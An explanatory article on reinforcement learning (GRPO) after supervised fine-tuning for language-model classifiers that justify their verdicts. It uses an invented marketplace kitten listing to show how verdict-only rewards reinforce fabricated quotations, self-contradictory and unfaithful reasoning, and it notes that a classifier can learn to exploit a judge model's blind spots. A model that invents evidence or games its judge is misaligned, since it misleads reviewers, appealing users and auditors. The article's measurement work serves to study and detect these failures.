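# Reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning for classifiers that reason: how the reward affects accuracy, consistency and invented justifications

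## The task, the two training stages and a running example

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as spam or not spam for an email, or invoice or memo for a scanned page. Most classifiers return only the category, perhaps with a probability. A large language model, which generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, can instead write its reasoning about the input first (the justification) and then the label (the verdict). Mei, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this "Explain-then-Detect" in *ExPO-HM*, a study of hateful memes. The model conditions each new token on the text before it, so the justification can influence the verdict, but it doesn't have to. Training can strengthen or weaken the link between the two.

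Some of the best-documented cases are in content moderation. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes models at Meta that receive an instruction, the text of a policy and the content under review, along with details such as the account name and follower count. The models work through the policy step by step, then print true-or-false answers in a fixed format. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two downloadable models that do much the same with any policy a developer supplies. A conventional safety classifier infers a policy from thousands of labelled examples without ever seeing the text, so it must be retrained when a rule changes.

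The same design is also used well outside moderation. Wei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves LLM Accuracy and Reasoning in Disease Classification*, trained small models to read a radiology report and list which of 13 findings it documents, giving phrases from the report as reasons. In *SHE* (2025), the label is how relevant a product is to a shopper's search. Models that judge other models' answers also fit this design, with verdicts such as "response A is better" as labels. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, distinguish judges that output only a score from "generative" ones, which write a critique first and take the score from it.

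### Why people want the justification

Writing reasons takes time and computing power. OpenAI, which uses a reasoning classifier internally, first runs smaller and faster models to pick out the content worth examining. It also acknowledges that a dedicated classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can be more accurate. The justification therefore has to be useful enough to warrant the extra time and computation, and it can be useful in review, appeals and audits.

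Human reviewers who receive a flagged post want to know what kind of attack it contains and why the system classified it as harmful, as Mei and colleagues point out. Whether an explanation helps them depends on its content. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with working moderators in which structured explanations cut decision time by a modest 7.4%. Generic explanations had no effect on speed, and moderators often ignored them.

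A model's reasons matter more in appeals, because the affected user reads them. *Risks & Benefits of LLMs & GenAI for Platform Integrity, Healthcare Diagnostics* (2025) lists vague rejection notices as a major frustration for sellers and app developers, and suggests that a language model could name the policy clause and the offending line of the listing. In the European Union, Article 17 of the Digital Services Act also requires platforms to give affected users a statement of reasons. The statement must include "the facts and circumstances relied on in taking the decision" and, where applicable, information on the use of automated means (Prighter, *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*). In a complaint concerning YouTube, the German civil-liberties organisation GFF reads the article as requiring an explanation that fits the specific case and lets the user make effective use of legal remedies. A model's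 justification is not itself such a statement, but a platform that drafts its statements from model output will pass on whatever the model invented, and the seller will have to contest wording that was not in her listing.

A second reviewer at the platform can also use the reasons. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (2026) deals with seller appeals that one reviewer has rejected and another must check. The first reviewer's apparent reasoning mistakes often come from missing information. A justification that lists its evidence would make it easier to see what that reviewer lacked.

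Auditors work on many decisions at once. The European Commission launched the DSA Transparency Database, a public database of statements of reasons, which Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024) discuss as a new transparency mechanism. Developers who use OpenAI's models can read the reasoning to see how a decision came about. An auditor who reads the reasoning for ten thousand decisions to learn what drives the classifier assumes that the written reasons are the ones that produced the decisions.

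### Supervised fine-tuning

Training usually starts with imitation. Someone collects inputs x together with target answers y, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts the model π so that it becomes more likely to produce each target. The loss, the quantity that training drives down, fits on one line:

L = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The model assigns each target token a probability given the input and the preceding target tokens. The loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, so it is zero if every target token gets probability 1. The sum covers only the response, so the model does not learn to reproduce the prompt (Jungo and Fischer, 2025, *Rule-Based Reinforcement Learning for Document Image Classification with Vision Language Models*). *X-Ragent* (2026), a system for chest X-rays that calls outside tools while it reasons, also excludes the text those tools return.

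This loss weights every token equally. If the target is a sixty-token justification followed by a two-token verdict, most of the training signal comes from the wording of the justification, and a sound paraphrase scores worse than the exact text. The model also never gets feedback on its own answers, because during training it always continues from the target's words.

The training target can be a full justification plus a verdict, or the verdict alone, and the choice matters a good deal. Wei and colleagues trained three models on disease labels with no reasoning. Afterwards, one of them, LLaMA 3.1 8B, listed the diseases without giving reasons, despite instructions in the prompt to give them.

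### Group Relative Policy Optimization

Reinforcement learning replaces the target answer with a score. The model writes its own answers, a scoring rule assigns each one a number, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The most common algorithm for classifiers that reason is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), needs a second network, typically about as large as the model, to estimate what score to expect. GRPO estimates this by averaging the scores of several answers to the same question.

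The recipe became widely known through *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025). One model, R1-Zero, was trained without SFT, using only rewards for correct answers and correct format. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek trained R1 itself by first fine-tuning on thousands of examples and then applying reinforcement learning, and researchers working on classification soon adopted the same order.

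One round of GRPO on one input goes like this.

1. Sample a group. The current model writes G answers, called rollouts, with enough randomness that they differ. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question, *DeepSeek-R1* 16, and Jungo and Fischer 8.

2. Score each rollout. In the simplest case the reward r is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it does not. Many projects add a few points for putting the reasoning and the verdict in the right places.

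3. Compute each rollout's advantage, which is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

   Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁ … r_G)) / std(r₁ … r_G)

4. Update the model. Rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, within limits that clipping and an optional penalty set.

An answer's advantage depends on the other answers in its group. In a group of six with one correct answer, that answer gets +2.24 and each of the others gets −0.45. With three correct out of six, the values are +1 and −1. If all six are correct, or all six wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The standard deviation is then zero as well, and implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*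 (2025) explains that dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all the answers agree. A proposal from 2025 drops the standard deviation for that reason, but this puts less weight on questions that the model almost always gets wrong, where a rare correct answer could be valuable.

Clipping works through a ratio ρ, the probability of a token or of a whole answer under the model as it now stands, divided by its probability under the model that sampled it. For each rollout the update tries to increase

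min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aᵢ) − β · KL

With ε = 0.2, there is no further gain from raising the probability of an answer with a positive advantage once it is 20% more likely than at sampling time, or from lowering the probability of an answer with a negative advantage once it is 20% less likely. This limits how far one batch of samples can move the model. If the trainer makes only one update per batch, as in *DeepSeekMath*, the ratio is exactly 1 at the update and clipping has no effect. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, a low ε discards the signal from many tokens, while a high ε can make training unstable.

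The last term penalizes drift, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's distribution over tokens and that of a fixed reference model, usually the model produced by SFT. The coefficient β sets the weight of this penalty, and its value varies widely. *DeepSeek-Math* set β to 0.04, while *DeepSeek-R1* set it to 0.001 and replaced the reference model every 400 steps. The Meta team set it to 0, and Liu and colleagues report that their moderation models did consistently better without the penalty. With β at 0, no term in the objective keeps the justifications close to the style or content the model learned in SFT.

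### Two kittens for 40 pounds

A small invented case shows what the arithmetic does to a justification. An online marketplace has this rule:

> Sellers may not offer live animals for sale. Exception: registered animal shelters may charge a rehoming fee.

A listing comes in from a private account:

> Two kittens, eight weeks old. £40 for the pair. Collection from my flat.

The true label is "violation" because the animals are alive, there is a price, and the seller is not a registered shelter. During training, the model samples six answers.

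A. "The listing offers two live kittens for £40. The seller is a private account, not a registered shelter, so the exception for rehoming fees does not apply. Verdict: violation."

B. "The seller writes 'pedigree kittens, cash only, more litters coming soon'. This is a commercial sale of live animals. Verdict: violation."

C. "I have compared the listing with the rule. Verdict: violation."

D. "A private seller wants £40 for two kittens. That looks like a contribution to costs, which the exception allows, so there is no violation. Verdict: violation."

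E. "The listing offers two live kittens for £40, and the rule bans the sale of live animals, except for rehoming fees at registered shelters. The seller is a private person, not a shelter, but £40 for two kittens looks like a contribution to costs, and the exception is meant for covering costs. Verdict: no violation."

F. "Nothing about this listing stands out. Verdict: no violation."

Under a verdict-only reward, A, B, C and D each score 1, while E and F score 0. The mean is 4/6, or 0.667, and the standard deviation is √(0.667 × 0.333), or 0.471. Each correct answer gets (1 − 0.667) / 0.471 = +0.71, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.667) / 0.471 = −1.41. (Software that divides by five instead of six when computing the standard deviation gives +0.65 and −1.29.) Adding a format reward would not change these numbers, because all six answers put some text before a verdict and would get the same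 bonus, which subtracting the mean removes.

A, B, C and D all receive the same reward. In *DeepSeekMath*'s version of outcome scoring, every token of a rollout receives that rollout's advantage, so the invented words "cash only" in B get +0.71, as does the word "violation". In the next case of a private seller with a litter of kittens, the model will be slightly more likely both to write A's argument and to make up a quotation. If anything, C is reinforced most strongly, because this version of GRPO also averages over the tokens of each answer. C is about a third as long as A, so each of its tokens carries about three times the weight.

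D and E both stretch the shelters' exception to cover a private seller, using nearly the same argument. E draws the conclusion that the argument supports and gets −1.41, while D contradicts itself and gets +0.71. F also gets −1.41, although it sets out none of the relevant facts and E sets out all of them and goes wrong at one step.

### Consistency, grounding and faithfulness

The six answers fail in different ways. A reward or test that catches one failure may miss the others, so it helps to consider the properties separately.

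An answer is consistent if its verdict follows from its justification. A, B and E are consistent. D is not, because a reader who covered up its last two words would expect "no violation". Consistency can be checked from the answer alone.

A justification is grounded if the input and the rules given to the model support what it says. A is grounded, but B is not, because it quotes words that do not appear in the listing. Such a justification is hallucinated whether or not the verdict is right. D and E report the listing accurately but claim the rule has a purpose that its text does not state. To check grounding, a reader needs the listing and the rule as well as the answer.

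| Answer | Verdict | Reward | Advantage | Consistent? | Grounded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 1 | +0.71 | yes | yes |
| B | right | 1 | +0.71 | yes | no, invented quotation |
| C | right | 1 | +0.71 | no argument to check | no claims to check |
| D | right | 1 | +0.71 | no | listing yes, rule no |
| E | wrong | 0 | −1.41 | yes | listing yes, rule no |
| F | wrong | 0 | −1.41 | no argument to check | no claims to check |

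The table has no column for faithfulness, because readers cannot judge it from the text alone. Reasoning is faithful if the verdict depended on it. A model that has simply learned to treat listings with the word "kittens" as violations could still produce A, word for word, even though the written reasoning had no effect on the verdict. The problem would show only when a registered shelter advertised kittens for a rehoming fee and the model banned that listing too. Testing for faithfulness requires an intervention, such as replacing A's reasoning with E's and checking whether the verdict changes. D hints at unfaithfulness without such an experiment, since its verdict evidently did not come from its argument. However, consistent reasoning can also be unfaithful, because a model can reach the verdict first and write a matching argument every time.

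A faithful explanation can also be ungrounded. If removing the made-up quotation from B changes the verdict, then B was faithful, but the model based its decision on evidence that does not exist. For the seller, that is arguably worse than an invented quotation that did not affect the verdict.

Researchers don't use these terms uniformly. Liu and colleagues at Meta use "faithfulness" for how well the model follows its instructions and "factuality" for whether it sticks to the facts in the policy. Their "factuality" is close to grounding as defined here. Wei and colleagues report "reasoning comprehensiveness", the share of predicted diseases for which the reasoning gives explicit support. This measure is closer to consistency than to grounding, and a model could score well on it by citing phrases that aren't in the report.

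## Measuring accuracy, consistency and grounding before training starts

Before training, a team should fix its test cases and judge prompts and measure accuracy, consistency, grounding and faithfulness separately on the starting model. Otherwise it can't tell later whether training made the justifications worse or they were poor to begin with. The starting measurements also give some indication of what to expect after training. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained models on 40 puzzle tasks. Tasks with clearer reasoning before reinforcement learning tended to have clearer reasoning afterwards (rank correlation 0.62).

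### Accuracy

Suppose the marketplace from the kitten example tests its classifier on 400 listings, 100 of which break the rule. The model flags 90 listings, and 72 of those are violations. Precision, the share of flagged listings that are violations, is 72/90, or 80%. Recall, the share of violations that the model flags, is 72/100, or 72%. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R), which gives 0.76 here and is low whenever either of them is low. Accuracy is higher, at 88.5%, but a model that never flagged anything would get 75%.

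These figures hold for one threshold. If the classifier also gives a confidence score, its developers can rank the listings from most to least suspicious and see how precision changes down the list. The area under the precision-recall curve summarizes this in one number. A common way to compute it is to average the precision at each true violation. If a list of five has violations in first, second and fourth place, the area is (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4)/3, or 0.92. A random ranking gets roughly the share of violations in the test set, 0.25 for the marketplace, so areas from test sets with different shares of violations aren't comparable. The area also averages over thresholds that nobody would use.

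Recall at 90% precision is closer to what a platform needs to know. It measures the share of violations the model catches when at most one flag in ten may be wrong. If the marketplace raises the threshold until the model flags 50 listings, 45 of them correctly, the model catches 45 of the 100 violations, and recall is 45%.

A few hundred cases leave all of this quite uncertain. These are 95% confidence intervals, computed with Wilson's formula:

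| Measure | Cases | Value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 354 of 400 | 88.5% | 85% to 91% |
| Recall | 72 of 100 | 72% | 63% to 80% |
| Precision | 72 of 90 | 80% | 71% to 87% |
| Precision at the higher threshold | 45 of 50 | 90% | 79% to 96% |

Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many cases. When two models are tested on the same listings, it is better to compare them case by case, using only the listings that exactly one of them gets right. If the trained model is right on 20 of these and wrong on 12, its accuracy is two points higher, but 32 flips of a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five.

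Precision also depends on how common violations are. The marketplace's model wrongly flags 18 of 300 clean listings, or 6%. If only 1% of live listings break the rule, then out of 10,000 listings the model flags 72 violations and 594 clean ones, and precision drops from 80% to 11%. None of these measures depends on the justification, so answers A, B, C and D in the kitten example all count as the same correct verdict.

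### Consistency

A judge model can check in bulk whether verdicts follow from their justifications, because it needs only the answers. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, define the CoT-answer consistency rate (CoT stands for chain of thought) as

consistency rate = answers the judge finds consistent / all answers

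In the kitten example, A, B and E are consistent and D is not. C and F contain no argument, and the definition does not specify how to count them. The consistency rate is 83% (5/6) if the judge passes them and 50% (3/6) if it doesn't. A team should decide how to count them beforehand and write the rule into the judge's prompt, since otherwise a model could raise its rate by giving no reasons.

Huang and colleagues worked with a model that answers questions about images and videos. After supervised fine-tuning, and before they applied any reinforcement learning, its consistency rate was 85.2% on mathematics questions with pictures and 82.3% on MMVU, a set of expert-level video questions. A single rate doesn't show whether the reasoning or the verdict was wrong in the inconsistent answers. In Video-R1-7B, a model from another group that had already gone through reinforcement learning, 18.4%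 of the MMVU answers combined sound reasoning with a wrong verdict, and only 2.5% combined flawed reasoning with a right one. Reporting the rate separately for right and wrong verdicts makes sense because a reward for correct verdicts favors flawed reasoning that ends in a right verdict over sound reasoning that ends in a wrong one.

In a second test from the same paper, Huang and colleagues kept the reasoning fixed, shuffled the answer options and asked the model to answer again. The fine-tuned model repeated its answer on only 31.4% of the MMVU questions. They attribute this to reasoning that ends in a letter, such as "the answer is (C)", which points to the wrong option once the order changes. The test suits classifiers that pick from a lettered list and judges that compare "response A" with "response B".

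*Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (Santano, 2026) divides inconsistent answers into six types to help identify what went wrong. The judge checks them in the order below and assigns the first that fits. The marketplace examples are invented.

| Type | What the judge finds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Absent reasoning | The text does not engage with the question | Answer C |
| Contradictory reasoning | The reasoning argues for incompatible conclusions | "The £40 makes this a sale. No sale is taking place." |
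| Apparent confusion | The reasoning is incoherent and leads nowhere | Loose remarks about kittens, flats and prices |
| Reasoning reversal | The conclusion points one way and the verdict the other | Answer D |
| Reasoning abandonment | The reasoning raises a point that the answer then ignores | "The type of account matters here", and then no look at the account |
| Perfunctory reasoning | The reasoning is too thin to have produced this verdict | Answer F |

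Santano applied the scheme to transcripts of three off-the-shelf models in safety tests. On open-ended moral questions, the judge found inconsistencies in about 1% of answers from DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro and in 10% from gpt-oss-120b. On multiple-choice questions, Gemini had the highest rate, 26%, and most of the flagged answers had perfunctory or absent reasoning. Choosing among fixed labels is more like answering multiple-choice questions than open-ended ones, so the multiple-choice figures are probably the better guide for a classifier. But incomplete records may explain some of the flags. Gemini provides only a summary of its reasoning, and one of the DeepSeek answers flagged for absent reasoning had an empty reasoning field.

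Answer B, with its made-up quotation, passes every one of these checks.

### Grounding

To check grounding, a judge needs something to compare the justification with. Two papers from February 2026, both about models that choose the better of two responses, use reference reasons for this.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, start from a dataset in which human experts chose between two responses and wrote down why. GPT-5 split these comments into three to seven separate points per case. The model under test lists its own reasons, usually five, and an evaluator model gives each human point a score from 0 to 1 for how well one of the model's reasons covers it. Each reason may match at most one human point, so a sweeping remark like "response B follows the instructions better" can't collect credit for several specific ones. Rationale Consistency is then

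RC = (1/N) Σₖ Sₖ / Hₖ

where Hₖ is the number of human points in case k and Sₖ is the highest total score that any one-to-one matching achieves.

In one case a user wanted advertisements for "Tips" of at most 100 characters that included the idea of playing a game in advance. The experts preferred response B. They noted that response A leaves out the product's name, uses hashtags and exceeds 100 characters, and that B omits the "in advance" idea. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose B, but o3's reasons included three of the experts' four points (75%), while o3-mini's included none (0%). Instead, o3-mini praised B for its emojis and for a heading that promised "Under 100 Characters", without checking the length of either response. Over the whole benchmark, o3-mini's reasons scored almost 50% lower than o3's at similar accuracy, and even the most advanced of the 19 models reached only about 0.4.

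A score of 0.4 means that many human points went unmatched, some of which may have been minor, not that 60% of the model's reasons are wrong. The more serious limitation is that invented reasons do not lower the score. Suppose the human points for the kitten listing are that the animals are alive, that there is a price, and that the seller is not a shelter. A covers all three. B covers only the first, so it scores 1/3, and it would score the same without the made-up quotation.

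Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, give each justification a yes or a no. A judge model extracts the decisive points from a reference rationale and asks whether the justification names them. Its prompt also tells it to reject justifications that invent reasons. Two measures follow:

spurious correctness = right verdicts with a rejected justification / right verdicts

fidelity score = right verdicts with an accepted justification / all cases

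The fidelity score equals accuracy × (1 − spurious correctness) and is unrelated to F1. Four of the six kitten answers have the right verdict, and of those four, a careful judge would accept only A's justification. Accuracy is therefore 67%, spurious correctness 75% and the fidelity score 17%. The next table shows models that Lai and colleagues tested without further training, on the same human-annotated comparisons that Wang and colleagues used.

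| Model | Accuracy | Spurious correctness | Fidelity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% | 44.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 76.5% | 37.9% | 47.4% |
| GPT-5-thinking | 76.0% | 11.7% | 67.1% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 78.1% | 5.6% | 73.7% |

GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5-thinking are half a point apart in accuracy, but the first is three times as likely to reach a right verdict on grounds the judge rejects. RRM-32B, a specialized judge from another group, matched Qwen3-14B in accuracy but had 59.0% spurious correctness. When Lai and colleagues trained a further model with each of these two, the model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving and the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse. This is only one pair of judges, but their accuracy alone would not have predicted the result.

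Lai and colleagues acknowledge that strict matching against a reference rationale could reject other sound justifications for the same verdict. They reply that the strongest models have very low rates of spurious correctness, which suggests that good judges mostly give the same reasons. That may hold when one of the compared responses contains a plain error, but it is less convincing for a borderline moderation case that falls under two clauses of a policy.

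An audit of hallucinated justifications needs a count of invented claims, which neither measure provides directly. Auditors can get this count without a reference rationale by splitting the justification into single claims and checking each one against the input and the rule. B makes four claims: the kittens are pedigree, the seller wants cash only, more litters are coming, and this is a sale of live animals. Three of them have no support in the listing.

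A team should report unsupported claims both per claim and per answer, because one rate can change while the other stays the same. If a model invents 2% of its claims, about 6% of its three-claim answers will contain an invention, compared with 26% of its fifteen-claim answers. So if training shortens the justifications, the per-answer rate falls even if the model still invents 2% of its claims. The per-claim rate falls if the model restates obvious facts, even if it invents as many claims as before. The team should also report the average number of claims per answer, because an answer with no claims, like C, has no unsupported ones.

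Wang and colleagues had a model check each item in a list of reasons for seven flaws. One flaw was commenting only on style. Another, praising one response without comparing it to the other, appeared in 17.8% of items before training. None of the seven flaws is a false statement about the input, so a team that wants to measure grounding has to add that one.

### Faithfulness

For faithfulness, Yu and colleagues propose Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), which cuts the reasoning short and measures how far the verdict's probability moves. Let p_T be the probability that the model gives its verdict y after the full reasoning of T tokens, and p_k the probability of the same verdict when the reasoning stops after k tokens and the model has to answer at once. Then

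CIR = (1/T) Σₖ JS(p_k, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two yes/no distributions with these probabilities:

JS(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − (H(p) + H(q))/2, with H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

It is zero if the probabilities are equal and, with base-2 logarithms, at most 1. This example uses only four stopping points in answer A to keep the arithmetic short. If the probabilities of "violation" at those points are 0.50, 0.60, 0.90 and 0.95, CIR is 0.09. A model that reacts to the word "kittens" might write the same text with probabilities of 0.93, 0.94, 0.95 and 0.95, giving a CIR of 0.0004.

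CIR values from puzzles can't be compared directly with those from classifiers. On a yes/no task, an undecided model starts with a probability near 0.5 for each answer, and the divergence between 0.5 and 1 is only 0.31. On a puzzle with thousands of possible answers, the starting probability of any one answer is near 0, so the divergence can approach 1. CIR is also low when the first sentence of the reasoning settles the answer and the rest elaborates on it, even if that first sentence was essential. Measuring CIR also requires the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

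Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) asks whether a reader could get to the verdict from the reasoning alone. Yu and colleagues first delete the answer wherever it appears word for word in the reasoning t, which leaves t′. A second model, the verifier, then follows t′ to an answer ŷ, once with the question q and once without it:

SR = 1 if ŷ(q, t′) = ŷ(t′), and 0 otherwise

The score is the average over all cases. SR shows only that the reasoning is complete enough to follow, not that the model used it. Yu and colleagues call it permissive because a text can pass with steps missing. A low score is therefore more informative than a high one. Before reinforcement learning, one model scored 0.23 on both CIR and SR, with 11% accuracy, on the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark.

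A classifier needs some changes to the procedure:

- Two guesses on a yes/no task agree by chance about half the time, so an SR of 0.5 may mean nothing. Yu and colleagues gave preference to tasks with many possible answers, and most moderation verdicts are not like that.
- The formula compares the verifier's two answers with each other and not with the model's verdict. On answer D the verifier would probably say "no violation" both times, and D would pass. It is worth recording whether the recovered verdict is also the one the model gave.
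- The verifier may reply that it found no answer. Two such replies would count as agreement under the formula as written, and should count as failures.
- Deleting the verdict word for word turns "there is no violation" into "there is no". Neutral label codes avoid this.

Both scores tend to rise with reasoning length. In the smallest Qwen model that Yu and colleagues trained, length correlated at 0.70 with CIR and 0.59 with SR, so a team should also record length. A stricter version of SR also removes paraphrases of the question, to stop a model from passing by copying the question. For a moderation classifier, the question includes the listing, and a well-grounded justification has to repeat parts of the listing, so the stricter version could remove needed evidence as well as needless copying.

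### How far to trust a judge model

All these measures except accuracy, the option-shuffling test and CIR depend on a second language model as a judge. Researchers have checked such judges against other judges and, on a much smaller scale, against people.

In two studies, different judges agreed closely on average scores. When Wang and colleagues replaced their evaluator, a Qwen3 model, with DeepSeek-R1, the scores of the tested models hardly changed (R² = 0.983). Yu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini as verifiers, though both come from the same company and may share their mistakes. Two judges can give a model the same average and still disagree about which of its answers are bad, so this agreement is good enough for comparing models but not for picking out individual decisions for review.

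Agreement on single cases is lower and depends on the judge. Lai and colleagues compared four open models with Gemini-3-Pro's yes-or-no decisions on three datasets and found F1 scores between 76 and 91. Matching one list of reasons to another seems fairly easy, as Wang and colleagues argue, while finding a subtle flaw is harder. Santano gave three judges the same prompt and 60 transcripts with known labels. Claude Opus 4.6 found 71% of the inconsistencies, Claude Haiku 4.5 found 63% and DeepSeek V4 Flash found 39%. Opus was right in 96% of the cases it flagged, but it missed all five transcripts with contradictory reasoning. These figures may overstate the judges' accuracy, because Santano made the flawed transcripts by editing real ones and repeatedly revised the scanner while testing it on them. With a recall of 71%, a measured inconsistency rate of 10% would suggest a true rate of around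 14%.

The comparisons with people are thin:

- Lai and colleagues had annotators repeat the judge's task on 53 answers from one model, and Gemini-3-Pro reached an F1 of 0.904 against them. By Gemini's own count about 60% of that model's correct answers had sound justifications, and a judge that accepted everything would then score 0.75.
- Huang and colleagues had experts rate 50 cases from each of two datasets. For the fine-tuned model they found 88% and 86% consistent, where GPT-4o-mini had found 85.2% and 82.3% on the full sets. The rates are close, but 44 out of 50 has a confidence interval from 76% to 94%, and similar rates don't show agreement on the same answers.
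- Wang and colleagues inspected 93 cases by hand to see whether GPT-5 had split the human comments properly. They report no human check of the matching itself.

Another problem with Lai and colleagues' setup is that Gemini-3-Pro wrote the reference rationales, judged the other models against them, and came out best itself. Models from other companies also did well, so self-preference probably doesn't explain the whole ranking, but the 5.6% in the table is less reliable than the other figures.

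A team can run its own check fairly cheaply. Two people label the same 200 or so justifications from the starting model, and the judge labels them too. Raw agreement is misleading here as well. If a person and the judge each call 80% of answers grounded, they will agree on 68% of cases by chance (0.8² + 0.2²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

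An observed agreement of 85% then gives a κ of only 0.53. The agreement between the two people shows how much agreement one can reasonably expect from the judge. The sample should include planted faults like those in B and D, since an ordinary sample may contain none of the rare failures. If a judge model will later supply the reward, the evaluation needs a different one, because training can teach the classifier to exploit the kinds of error the first judge misses.

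## The supervised stage and how much of it to do

Once a team has measured the starting model, it has to decide what the model should imitate before reinforcement learning, and for how long. GRPO can only reinforce answers that the model samples. If the model gives the right verdict on a listing 1% of the time, only about 8% of groups of eight answers will contain a right one, and the rest provide no training signal. Supervised fine-tuning can raise that rate, settle the output format and provide examples of good reasoning. It can also make the model so likely to give one answer that all eight in a group are the same, which leaves GRPO with nothing to compare.

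The options differ in what the model imitates. For the kitten listing they would look like this:

| First stage | Training target | Main attraction |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | An empty reasoning section, then "violation" | Uses labels the platform already has |
| Justifications from a stronger model | That model's own reasoning, with or without its verdict | Shows how to work through a case |
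| Justifications written to the label | Reasoning by a model that was told "violation" | Covers every labelled case, including the hard ones |
| Policy text | The rule on live animals and its exception | Needs no labelled cases |
| No supervised stage | None | Leaves the model's range of answers as it is |

### Labels with the reasoning left empty

The radiology study by Wei and colleagues tested the cheapest option. GPT-4o labelled 2,000 chest X-ray reports, and three small models learned to reproduce those labels after an empty reasoning section. GRPO then used the same 2,000 reports, with this reward:

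reward = 0.8 × accuracy + 0.2 × format

Accuracy here is the average of precision and recall over the diseases the model lists. The format score is zero if the reasoning section is empty or only repeats the list. Nothing in the reward measures whether the reasons are good.

The next table gives results on 100 reports labeled by human experts. Each cell shows scores for the untrained model, the model after SFT and the model after GRPO. Reasoning recall is the share of the true diseases that the reasoning mentions, and comprehensiveness is the same measure for the predicted diseases.

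| Model | F1 | Reasoning recall | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.22 → 0.64 → 0.73 | 0.44 → 0.46 → 0.73 | 0.74 → 0.66 → 0.92 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.23 → 0.78 → 0.83 | 0.17 → 0 → 0.65 | 0.42 → 0 → 0.74 |
| Phi-3 | 0.43 → 0.63 → 0.71 | 0.40 → 0.72 → 0.71 | 0.61 → 0.96 → 0.94 |

SFT accounts for most of the improvement in F1. GRPO raised it further in eight of nine comparisons across three test sets. The system answers each report five times and takes the majority answer, and LLaMA's gain from GRPO depends on this vote. Its single answers averaged 0.75 before GRPO and 0.74 after. Wei and colleagues say GRPO makes the answers more varied, which makes voting more effective.

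LLaMA lost its reasoning when trained on bare labels, but Phi-3 scored much higher on both reasoning measures than before. LLaMA's recovery is probably due in large part to the GRPO prompt, which, unlike the SFT prompt, included a worked example with the reasoning filled in. The example presumably led the model to write reasons in at least some rollouts, which the format reward could then favor. If every rollout had left the reasoning section empty, all of them would have had the same format score, and the format reward could not have favored any of them.

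The quality of the recovered reasoning is less clear. Two radiologists compared explanations from before and after GRPO for 50 reports. One preferred the later version by 30 to 17 and the other by 18 to 11, with no preference in the remaining cases. Choosing at random would produce a split at least as uneven as 30 to 17 about 8% of the time. In the full system, the untrained model also merges the five sets of reasons into one explanation, so the reader gets a text from a model that did not make the decision.

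Wei and colleagues also tried replacing GRPO with further SFT on 200 reports with reasons written by GPT-4o. On two of the test sets, this gave higher reasoning recall than GRPO for all three models, while GRPO had the better F1 in four of the six comparisons. On the third test set, the published confidence intervals for F1 and reasoning recall are identical, which looks like a copying error. So 200 written justifications may be enough to get the model to mention its reasons, though neither F1 nor reasoning recall measures how often it invents them.

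### Reasoning from a stronger model

A much smaller number of examples can make a difference if they show the model how to work through a problem. Yu and colleagues took eight puzzle tasks, including small sudokus, rotating a matrix and counting bits, on which causal importance (CIR) and sufficiency (SR) had ended up near zero after reinforcement learning for correct answers. They then restarted training and had the model imitate 2, 8, 64 or 512 step-by-step solutions, which OpenAI's o3-mini had written as if for a student, before the same reinforcement learning.

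In the supervised stage, Yu and colleagues trained the model on the reasoning text without the final answer, because they wanted to teach a way of approaching the task rather than the task itself. Label-only SFT teaches a model to go straight from the input to the answer. Their model practised the reasoning steps instead, and only reinforcement learning rewarded it for the answers those steps led to. The separation isn't perfect, since a worked solution usually contains its result.

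These are approximate values at the end of reinforcement learning:

| Expert traces | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Final accuracy was about 0.3 without traces and roughly 0.5 to 0.63 with the larger sets. The first two examples raised sufficiency more than the next 500 did. Two examples are far too few to teach a model sudoku, so the model could probably write such reasoning already but rarely did, and a reward for answers alone did not favor it.

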